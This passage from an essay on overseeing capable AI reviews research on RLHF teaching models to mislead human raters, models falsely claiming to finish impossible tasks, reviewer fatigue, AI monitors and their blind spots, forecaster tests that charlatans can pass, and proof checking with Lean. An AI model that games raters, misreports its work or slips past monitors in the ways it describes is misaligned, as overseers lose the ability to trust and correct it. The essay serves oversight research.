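| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

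Raters approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that with the general preferences, approval rose by 9.4 points while accuracy fell by 1.8. In the first row, the raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two answers, which is worse than random guessing.

Most of this came from better presentation. The original reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which raters noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it invented statistics and quotations that people found convincing. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, a program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's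 first test.

When the researchers trained on the true answers instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward had caused the problem.

But the reward in this experiment may have been worse than most developers would use. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the reward model in the reading task was never given the passage, so it could not tell true arguments from false ones. The model in training was given only the opening of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. A model trained under these conditions can still learn to be persuasive even though it can't learn to be right.

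Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, gave both models the full passage, and used a newer model that reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy was barely better than guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result seems to depend on details of the setup. They did not repeat the experiment with human raters, and they don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. For the programming task they found milder flaws, such as problem descriptions cut short in about a third of cases, and would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect.

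In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers said they had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate raters who lack the time to check a long document for every answer. They added that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, although the richest companies may be able to avoid this.

That is a fair description of some raters, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice, and readers could not have known about the missing passage. The reading results are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces a misleading model, but better evidence of what happens when the scorer cannot see the facts. The eight-year-old who picks the most sensible-sounding business plan is in the same position as that reward model.

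*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern with different materials. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, reported as a 48% increase, but it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading with literally true statements). The increases were large in a test about selling products and smaller in one about political neutrality, where they ranged from 4.1% for paltering to 9.8% for weasel words.

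A rater who suspects a mistake might ask the model whether it is sure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this can make matters worse. The models tended to treat the question as evidence that their first answer was wrong, and the effect built up over several turns. If a model gives way to a mistaken challenge as readily as to a correct one, the overseer learns very little when it changes its answer. The researchers think RLHF is responsible, but they couldn't look inside the models to confirm it.

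### Claims to have finished impossible work

A model can also mislead its overseer by saying that it has done a job when it hasn't. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave OpenAI's models an impossible programming task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model in April, reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

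This was one task, and GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions in Apollo's other tests of the same kind. But it was the newest of the three models and made the false claim most often, so greater ability had not made the models more honest on this point. OpenAI's study of coding work inside the company found that GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to act as though it had done work that already existed, though nearly all the misbehaviour in that study was minor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the next family of models was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though the absolute rates were low.

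Apollo could count the false claims because it knew beforehand that nobody could finish the task. An ordinary rater doesn't know this, so a false claim can score higher than an honest admission of failure. Suppose a model gets 1 point when a rater believes it has finished, *r* points when it admits that it failed, and nothing when the rater catches a false claim. If the rater catches false claims with probability *p*, a false claim scores 1 − *p* on average, which is more than an admission scores whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *r*.

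In the programming task that Wen and colleagues ran, raters accepted 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs. If each accepted program earned one point, a false claim of success would earn 0.479 points on average. Admitting failure would score better only if raters gave it nearly half as many points as a success, and few people would do that.

Heavy penalties for caught lies only work if raters are fairly accurate. If raters catch a false claim with probability *p* and deduct *c* points when they do, the claim earns (1 − *p*) − *pc* on average. Suppose they catch only 5% of false claims and admitting failure earns 0.1. The penalty then has to exceed 17 points for honesty to earn more. But raters also reject good work by mistake. If they do this 10% of the time, a model that has finished the task and says so will earn 0.9 − 1.7 = −0.8 points on average under a 17-point penalty, and would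 do better to pretend that it had failed.

This is one possible explanation for false claims of completion, but it doesn't show why GPT-5.5 makes them. Developers often score coding models with automated tests as well as human ratings. Those tests can create the same problem if they check less than the task requires, as the two easy tests did in the experiment.

### What a human reviewer can keep up with

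The arithmetic treats *p* as fixed, but the chance of catching a false claim depends on who is checking and how much there is to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this chance tends to fall as people use these systems more. This position paper brings together decades of research on automation and applies it to AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps by themselves.

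Part of the problem is anchoring. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making up their own minds. Raters nearly always see the model's answer first, because that is what they are rating. In the reading task above, the raters saw the question together with a finished argument for one of the answers, and had three minutes to judge it. They could have answered the question before looking at the argument, but that takes longer and only works for people who can answer the question.

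Another part is complacency, the tendency to stop watching closely when a system seems to work well. An agent may ask its user for permission repeatedly, and users who keep approving harmless requests stop reading them. This is fairly natural, because if 99 requests out of 100 are fine, reading them all mostly turns up nothing. But the hundredth request might be to delete a folder that somebody needs.

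The user of an agent also has far more to read than the rater of a single answer: the plan, the model's reasoning, the tools it uses and the results that come back. The agent produces all this faster than anyone can review it. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who cope by treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or by assuming, as Wen's raters did, that code is correct if it passes its tests.

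More accurate models don't necessarily leave people with less to check. In conversations where users had reported factual errors, individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4. But according to OpenAI, its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims in each one. A reader who needs the whole response to be right gains very little and has more claims to check.

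Over time, overseers can lose the skills they need for the job. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. As a machine does more, its operators get less practice and are less prepared to take over when it fails. An adult who approves an agent's work for ten years may know less about that work than at the start, while the child in Cotra's story will at least know more about business by then.

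Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers build deliberate pauses into their systems, and that employers rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue, and make sure they keep using their skills. These ideas are sensible, but the paper reports no trial of them with AI agents. They also warn of a feedback loop, since companies can use people's approvals as training data. A request that a tired user approved without proper scrutiny would then count as an example of good behaviour.

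### Rubrics, more time and AI critics

Many people would reply that all this shows only that the ratings were careless, and that better methods of rating would repair them.

One such method is a rubric, which is a list of specific things that a good answer should contain, with marks for each. HealthBench is a test of medical answers that works this way. A rubric is harder to charm than a person who just gives an overall impression, but a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the criteria. OpenAI therefore now takes marks off for answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds some for shorter ones. These are HealthBench scores for four of its models, as OpenAI reports them:

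| Model | Average length in characters | Raw score | Score adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 comes first on the raw scores and GPT-5.6 Sol comes last. After the adjustment for length, GPT-5.1 comes last and Sol is within a point of the leader. This is an improvement, and it was possible because length is easy to count and OpenAI could run its models at different lengths to measure the effect on the score. A model may also gain points in ways that nobody has thought to measure, and the scores can't be adjusted for those.

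Giving raters more time helps if they make mistakes because they are rushed. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could do the task when they had long enough. In the programming task, raters spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they still made more mistakes. We can't infer much from an 18-second difference about what an hour would do. More time is also expensive, and it won't help raters who couldn't understand the work even if they had a month.

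The most promising of the three is probably the AI critic, a second model that points out faults to the human rater. It reads fast and does not get bored. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on AI assistance for raters had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind raters most need help with.

OpenAI has since published figures for a similar system. An AI monitor reads records of its coding agents' work and grades any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people then review mainly the records graded 3 or 4. OpenAI reports that the monitor caught 100% of the sabotage attempts in one collection and 99.1% in another. It also ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real records that staff had graded 3, and the monitor gave a grade of at least 3 in 97.6% of the runs. On 63 borderline records the figure was 69%. These results are very good for faults that the company already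 knows about, and no team of people could read as many records.

OpenAI also tested how the monitor would handle kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated, by removing one category at a time from the monitor's instructions and rerunning it on cases of that kind. The monitor still noticed nearly all the serious cases, giving 95% of them at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half a 3, so most would not have reached a person under the usual review process. OpenAI is developing further stages of review to pick up unusual cases with lower grades.

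AI critics also make mistakes. In another of OpenAI's tests, a monitor read a model's written reasoning about a health question and had to judge whether the model had used a particular piece of evidence. The monitor also had the correct answer. When the model considered that answer but gave a different one, the monitor sometimes reported that the model had used the evidence, while noting that it wasn't sure which answer the model had chosen. This looks a lot like anchoring. Instructing the monitor to work out the model's final answer first helped only a little, though these errors were rare.

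A human reviewer could find this mistake by rereading the reasoning. OpenAI's staff could calculate what share of serious cases the monitor caught because they could decide for themselves which of the 21 records were serious. Nobody can supply those labels for work that no person can judge, so a developer could not directly measure how much the critic missed.

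## Forecasters who pass a test without knowing anything

Anyone who judges a weather forecast can see by the next evening whether it rained. Even so, a forecaster who knows only how the tester will judge him can often pass about as reliably as one who knows the true probabilities. Economists have studied this problem since the 1990s, in a literature that Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls "strategic hypothesis testing", and many of their results are discouraging for testers.

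The papers usually call the tester Alice and the forecaster Bob. Bob claims to know the chance of rain. He may be an expert, who knows it and reports it honestly, or a charlatan, who knows nothing about the weather and only wants to pass. Alice doesn't know the probabilities herself. She wants a test that experts nearly always pass and charlatans usually fail.

### A test that lasts one day

Suppose Alice can test Bob's forecast on only one day. She can't reasonably fail him for saying "30%", whether or not it rains, because both outcomes are common when the chance is 30%. So she fails him only if he says more than 90% and it stays dry, or less than 10% and it rains. An expert who says 95% fails one time in 20, and an expert who says 60% never fails. Whatever the true chance of rain, an expert passes at least 90% of the time.

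A charlatan who says 50% always passes.

A stricter test doesn't help. If Alice also failed Bob for saying 80% on a day that stayed dry, she would fail an expert one time in five whenever the chance of rain really was 80%. To pass every expert at least 90% of the time, she has to accept any forecast between 10% and 90%, whether or not it rains. Foster and Vohra (2011) argue in *Calibration* that with any one-day test, a tester who wants to be fair to experts has little choice but to pass everyone.

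### Calibration

More days give Alice more to work with. If Bob says 50% for a hundred days and it rains on 90 of them, she has good reason to fail him. The usual check of this kind is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when he says 30%, on about 70% of the days when he says 70%, and so on. To measure his error, Alice groups the days by forecast, finds the gap in each group between the forecast and the share of wet days, and averages the gaps:

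*K* = Σ (*n*ₚ / *T*) × |*r*ₚ − *p*|

Here *T* is the number of days, *n*ₚ is the number of days on which Bob forecast *p*, and *r*ₚ is the share of those days on which it rained. Suppose Bob said 70% on 60 days and it rained on 36 of them, and he said 20% on 40 days and it rained on 8. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so his error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6 points.

An expert's error shrinks towards zero as the number of days grows, but many real pundits do badly. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time.

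Calibration is a poor measure of how much a forecaster knows. If wet and dry days alternate forever, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who gets every day right. A third forecaster, who says 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry day, has a calibration error of 10 percentage points, although his forecasts are far more useful than the first forecaster's.

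### How to be calibrated in any weather

Saying 50% every day works only if it rains about half the time. A charlatan needs a method that works in any weather, and no fixed rule does. A hostile rainmaker who knows Bob's rule could make it rain exactly when the rule gives a forecast below 50%. It would then rain on 100% of the days with those forecasts and 0% of the others, so Bob's error would be at least 50 points.

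Bob can defend himself by choosing his forecasts partly at random. In 1998 Foster and Vohra published a proof that a randomised method can make a forecaster calibrated on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. The method works even if the rainmaker remembers all of Bob's past forecasts, as long as the rainmaker chooses each day's weather without seeing Bob's forecast for that day. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recounts that journals repeatedly rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

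Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a simple version for a forecaster who only ever says 25% or 75%. Bob counts as roughly calibrated if it rains on no more than half of his 25% days and on at least half of his 75% days. Each evening he works out two errors:

- *e* = (share of his 25% days that were wet − ½) × (share of all days on which he said 25%)
- *d* = (½ − share of his 75% days that were wet) × (share of all days on which he said 75%)

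If *d* is zero or less, he says 75% next. If *d* is positive but *e* is not, he says 25%. If both are positive, he says 25% with probability *d* / (*d* + *e*) and 75% otherwise.

Suppose after 100 days Bob has said 25% on 60 days, 33 of them wet, and 75% on 40 days, 16 of them wet. Then *e* = 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 and *d* = 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04, so he says 25% with probability 4/7. If it rains tomorrow, a 25% forecast will make *e* worse and a 75% forecast will make *d* better. If it stays dry, a 25% forecast will make *e* better and a 75% forecast will make *d* worse. Bob has set the odds so that in either case the expected worsening and the expected improvement cancel out when each is weighted by the size of the error it affects. The remaining error is due to chance, and its total grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of days, so the average error per day goes to zero.

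Hart proves that *N*³ days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 1/*N*. That is 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points, and 8,000 days, or nearly 22 years, for an error of 5.

Alice might look for patterns that calibration misses. Suppose the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry ones. Always forecasting a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, but if Alice looks only at the days that follow two dry ones, she will find that it rained on every one. However, Foster and Vohra describe a theorem that in the long run a charlatan can pass all such checks at once, even if Alice applies every checking rule that a computer could run.

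### Why replacing the test doesn't help

Calibration might simply be a bad test. But Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the same problem affects any test that meets a few reasonable conditions. In the version with finite data, the theorem assumes the following:

- Alice gives her verdict after a fixed number of days.
- She judges Bob only on the forecasts he made and the weather that followed.
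- An expert passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the true law of the weather. (A law gives the chance of rain on each day after every possible history, and Alice rules none out.)
- Bob knows the test, can randomise, and can do any calculation he needs.

A charlatan therefore has a randomised method that passes with probability 1 − ε, or as close to that as he likes, on every sequence of weather. The proof treats the test as a game between Bob, who picks a forecasting method, and the rainmaker, who picks a law. Let *V* be the probability that Bob passes.

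1. Suppose the rainmaker has to announce his law first. Bob then uses that law to forecast, which makes him an expert, so *V* is at least 1 − ε.
2. The rainmaker gains nothing by choosing among several laws at random and announcing only the odds. A lottery over laws is itself a law, and Bob can forecast with that one.
3. Now suppose Bob has to go first. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that in a game like this, where both sides can randomise, moving first makes no difference to the value a player can secure. In symbols, max over methods of (min over laws of *V*) = min over laws of (max over methods of *V*). Alice's fixed deadline matters here, because it ensures that *V* varies smoothly enough with the law for the theorem to apply.
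4. By the first two steps, the right-hand side is at least 1 − ε, so the left-hand side is too. Bob therefore has one randomised method that works against every law. "It will rain on exactly these days" is also a law, so the method works on every sequence.

The third step is surprising because, as Hart points out, "for every *y* there is an *x*" doesn't usually imply "there is one *x* that works for every *y*". Every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of all children. Randomisation makes the inference valid here.

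The proof shows that such a method exists but doesn't construct it. Bob can use Pomatto's easy method to pass a calibration test, but he might never find a method that passes some other test.

Keeping the test secret doesn't protect Alice if she draws it at random and Bob knows the odds, because he can treat the whole lottery as a single test and the theorem applies again. But no single method passes every such test, according to Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, so secrecy can protect Alice if Bob has no idea what she might use.

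### Complete theories and longer tests

Alice can do better if Bob hands over a complete theory at the start, including what he would forecast after events that may never happen. In Pomatto's example, Bob's theory gives the probability that each passing swan is white. Alice uses it to find a number *n* so large that, according to the theory, there is less than a 1% chance that the first *n* swans are all white and a black one turns up later. She fails Bob only if that happens.

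An expert fails less than 1% of the time. A charlatan who picks one of several theories at random gives Alice one of several values of *n*. If the run of white swans is longer than the largest of these values and then a black swan appears, he fails whichever theory he picked.

To find *n*, Alice needs Bob's forecasts for the days after a long run of white swans, and that run may never occur. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) observe in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* that she can't run tests of this kind on a forecaster who reports only the next day's chances. She also has to give up her deadline. As long as every swan so far has been white, a black one could still come, and if she had to pass Bob for good by a fixed date, a charlatan could beat the test again.

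The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it means only that for every charlatan there is some sequence that would expose him. That sequence might be a million white swans followed by a black one, which may never occur. Olszewski and Sandroni explicitly do not claim that he is likely to fail.

More data alone doesn't solve the problem. Shmaya proved that if Bob gives only next-day forecasts and Alice allows every possible law, a charlatan can pass even an infinitely long test. (His result covers all tests except some that mathematicians can define only with the help of the axiom of choice.)

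Alice could instead rely on something she already knows about the weather. Suppose she is sure that each day is like a toss of the same coin, with a fixed but unknown bias. She can make Bob state the chance of heads in advance and fail him if it differs by more than 2 percentage points from the share of heads in 10,000 tosses. An expert will almost never fail, while a charlatan who picks his number at random will pass about 4% of the time. The second step of the proof no longer works because Bob would have to forecast with a lottery over coins, which the test doesn't allow because such a lottery is not a coin with a fixed bias.

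The advantage disappears if Alice lets Bob start unsure of the bias and learn from the tosses. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, study such processes, in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Alice can catch a charlatan with infinitely many tosses, but he can pass any test that ends after a fixed number of tosses, even one long enough for her to estimate the bias as accurately as she likes.

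Foster and Vohra describe a test by Al-Najjar and colleagues in which Bob must name a date by which he will have learned enough to give sharp predictions. The test also works only for a restricted class of laws. If Alice is wrong about the class, she may fail somebody who is right.

### A second forecaster

People rarely judge a forecaster on his own, so Alice might compare Bob with the weather office. In one of Pomatto's examples, Bob passes if he gave the sequence that occurred a higher probability than a known benchmark did. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences. Bob can copy the office's probabilities, pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible, and raise the probabilities of all the others slightly, in proportion. He then beats the office on the other 1,023 sequences, so he has a 99.9% chance of passing whatever the weather.

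Alice could demand that Bob beat the office by a factor of 20. If the office's probabilities are correct, nobody has more than a 5% chance of doing that. But an expert who agrees with the office will also fail.

Bob's trick worked because he knew the office's forecasts in advance. A rival he can't predict is a much better check. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, give a test that picks out the informed forecaster from a pair, as reliably as Alice wants, within a fixed time. The test works only if one of them is informed. Two charlatans can each pass a comparative test with false forecasts, even without coordinating.

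Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, use money instead of a verdict. Alice pays Bob the difference between his Brier score and his rival's, plus a small bonus. The Brier score rewards forecasts for being close to the truth, and if the true chance of rain is *p*, Bob says *b* and his rival says *c*, Bob can expect

2(*p* − *c*)² − 2(*p* − *b*)² + bonus.

An expert has *b* = *p*, so he never expects to lose. Suppose a charlatan thinks the true chance could be 20% or 80%, says 50% to be safe, and faces a rival who knows the answer. With a bonus of 0.05, he expects −0.18 + 0.05 = −0.13, and does better to turn the contract down. This works with a single day of weather, but it assumes the charlatan judges the contract by its worst case and thinks his rival may be an expert. Two charlatans who give identical forecasts both collect the bonus, which is a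 concern if both forecasters are copies of the same AI model.

### Charlatans with limited computers

Sandroni's theorem puts no limit on the calculations Bob can do. Fortnow and Vohra found a test that exploits the limits of real computers, as Foster and Vohra explain in their survey. Alice reads the outcomes, written as zeros and ones, as a large number followed by a list of its factors. If the factors are correct and Bob had not given them a high probability, he fails. Alice can run this test quickly, but a charlatan can be sure of passing only if he can factor the numbers himself. Nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

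This protects Alice only from charlatans with limited computing power. Foster and Vohra conclude that one should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. Human overseers are in this position whenever they give a simple test to a much more capable AI system.

### Making mistakes expensive

These papers all define an expert as somebody who already knows the answer. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026), an expert is instead somebody who can do some research before he answers, which a charlatan can't do. To test Bob, Alice offers him a payment. If he accepts, he names the outcome he thinks least likely and pays a penalty if it happens.

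Their example has two outcomes and two theories, and each theory gives a different outcome a 75% chance. A pilot study points to the right theory 75% of the time. Suppose Bob thinks the theories equally likely, the payment is 45, the penalty is 100 and the study costs 5 (these amounts are illustrative). A charlatan has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so he expects 45 − 50 = −5 and refuses. An expert can cut that chance to 37.5% by running the study, so he expects 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5 and accepts.

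However, a charlatan who is 90% sure of one theory, for no good reason, thinks he has only a 30% chance of paying, so he expects a payoff of 15 and accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if every expert would accept a contract, a charlatan will also accept it under at least some beliefs, and under all beliefs if experts can't do research. So the contract deters charlatans who know they are ignorant, but it is less useful against overconfident ones. It also requires a penalty that Bob will actually have to pay.

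### Knowledge without good intentions

In these papers, the charlatan lacks knowledge and the expert always reports honestly. None of them includes a forecaster who knows the weather but lies about one particular storm, as Cotra's Schemer might, so even a perfect solution to Alice's problem would not distinguish a Saint from a Schemer.

The results about preparation do carry over to AI models. If a well-prepared charlatan passes almost as often as an expert, Alice learns almost nothing from a pass, even though she saw the true outcome every day. Developers who train a model on a test, or on tasks very similar to it, give the model something like Bob's advantage. Whether the model then finds a method like Bob's is an empirical question, because the theorem shows only that one exists. The same test can still be informative about a candidate who hasn't prepared for it, as it was with Tetlock's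 pundits. It therefore seems better to keep some tests well away from training than to stop testing.

A forecaster's good record on past days can also be a poor guide to tomorrow's weather, which is what Alice wants to know. Sandroni and Shmaya explain that a charlatan can do as well as an expert on any test of next-day forecasts, but that no method will bring his forecasts close to the expert's under every possible law of the weather.

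Foster and Vohra see a similar problem with fund managers, who can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding a small chance of enormous losses. A manager who reports steady profits while running a 5% risk of ruin each year has about a 60% chance of avoiding ruin for ten years.

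## Proofs that a weak checker can verify

Bob could pass Alice's tests without knowing anything because he was free to randomise and she had to accept whatever an expert might have said. Computer scientists have found tests in which the tester makes the random choices, and even a liar with unlimited computing power fails almost every time.

These tests rely on answers that are much easier to check than to find, as in Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but little time to confirm that 89 × 97 works.

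### Telling two graphs apart

Some true claims have no short answer that the checker can multiply out. Take graphs, meaning sets of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are the same if you can rename the dots of one and get the other. Suppose one graph is a ring of six dots and another is two separate triangles. Both have six dots and six lines, and every dot touches two lines, but no renaming turns one graph into the other.

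A prover can show that two graphs are the same by stating how to rename the dots of one to get the other. The obvious way to show that they differ is to rule out every renaming, and there are 720 renamings for six dots and about 3 × 10⁶⁴ for 50.

In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a much quicker way for a prover to convince a weak checker that two graphs differ:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
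2. She shuffles the names of its dots at random and draws it again.
3. She shows the prover the new drawing and asks which graph it came from.
4. If he is wrong, she rejects his claim. If he is right, she repeats the test with a new toss and a new shuffle.

If the graphs differ, a prover who can tell them apart is right every time. If they are the same, any shuffled drawing is equally likely to have come from either, so it contains no information about the coin. The prover can only guess, so he passes each round half the time. His chance of passing 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

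By Bayes' rule, each right answer doubles the odds that the claim is true. The rounds are independent because the checker tosses again for each one. A checker who starts with a one in 1,000 chance that the graphs differ will, after 20 right answers, have odds of about 1,050 to 1 that they do. The child's tests, by contrast, did not change the odds between Saint and Schemer.

### Checking a sum that is too long to add up

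An interactive proof is any procedure like this, in which a checker with limited time questions a prover who may be lying. IP is the class of problems whose answers a checker can verify this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE includes working out who wins many board games with a cap on the number of moves, which could take longer than the age of the universe.

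In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. The proof's main tool is a way to check a sum without adding up all its terms. Suppose a prover claims that *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* + 2*xy* adds up to 7 over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The real total is 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

1. The checker asks for a formula that gives the total over *y* for any *x*. The true one is 4*x* + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, which would expose him. He sends 5*x* + 1, whose values add up to 7.
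2. She picks a random *x*, say 10. His formula gives 51, and the true total is 41, so he now has to defend a false claim about *y* alone.
3. She asks for a formula for *f*(10, *y*). The true one is 21*y* + 10. He sends 31*y* + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51.
4. She picks a random *y*, say 7. His formula gives 227. She works out *f*(10, 7) herself, gets 157, and rejects the claim.

The liar escapes only if a random number happens to fall where his false formula agrees with the true one, and two different straight lines meet at most once. With 100 variables the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the checker needs only 100 rounds and a single calculation of *f*. If no variable appears to a higher power than 3 and she picks from more than 10³⁰ numbers, a liar's chance of escaping is below 300 in 10³⁰. (Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so the numbers stay manageable.)

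To cover all of PSPACE, Shamir turned a memory-limited calculation into a statement of the form "for every move there is a reply such that for every next move...". He then rewrote it as sums and products, and added steps that keep the formulas short.

These proofs work only if the checker has a precise claim to test, makes random choices that the prover can't predict, and carries out her own steps without error. A prover who knew the result of the coin toss would pass every round of the graph test. If the checker always draws the first graph a little more neatly than the second, a lying prover can tell from the neatness how the coin landed.

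Shamir's theorem also allows the prover unlimited power, but a real AI system can't prove an answer it can't find. Later protocols, beginning with one by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum in 2008, reduced the prover's extra work for many ordinary calculations.

### Lean and the 722 manuscripts

A reader can check a written mathematical proof line by line, without a conversation. But a long proof can exhaust its readers. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. Referees spent years on it and could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Hales then set out to have a computer check it.

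Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a programming language for proofs of this kind. In Lean, a statement is a type, roughly a description of what a piece of code must produce, and a proof is a program of that type. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof fits the statement and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The kernel is far simpler than the AI models that now write such proofs. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how or why a model found it, or on whether the model is a Saint or a Schemer.

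The kernel could have a bug, and a model trained to get proofs accepted might learn to exploit it. One defence is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people. According to Lean's website, a public benchmark of independent checkers went live in 2026.

In February 2026, OpenAI posted attempts at ten research problems, written in ordinary mathematical prose, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without experts. In August it published ten more results. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), each of these came with a formal proof that a machine can re-check.

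On 6 October, OpenAI announced a far larger release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). It contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Fewer than half of the manuscripts had proofs in Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results were formalised.

OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results might have problems. On 7 October, a day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. A tired reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but a Lean proof that depended on it would not have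 compiled.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which make up more than half of the total, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

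The more problems a model tries and fails to solve, the more convincing but wrong informal proofs can get into the collection. For illustration, suppose the model solved 350 problems, and for 1% of the other 3,650 it wrote a wrong proof that looked right to whoever selected the manuscripts. About 37 of the 387 selected proofs would then be wrong, or nearly one in ten. If the kernel works, it accepts no wrong proofs, so nobody needs to know how many attempts the model made.

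Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This seems right, because people have to check the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven of them were relevant, and only one had been verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

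### Is it the right statement?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as typed, but a person still has to decide whether that is the statement they meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero also gives zero. These conventions are convenient for programmers, but somebody who forgets them can write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture and is much easier to prove. Contradictory conditions are worse. "Every odd multiple of four is prime" has a valid proof, because there are no odd multiples of four.

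Lean also lets people add assumptions of their own, so a reader should list the assumptions behind a proof before relying on it.

Checking the statement is still far less work than reading the whole proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and its proof fills more than a hundred pages. But some statements depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means, so checking them takes an expert. The expert has to recognise whether the statement expresses the intended question, but doesn't have to be as good as the model at finding proofs.

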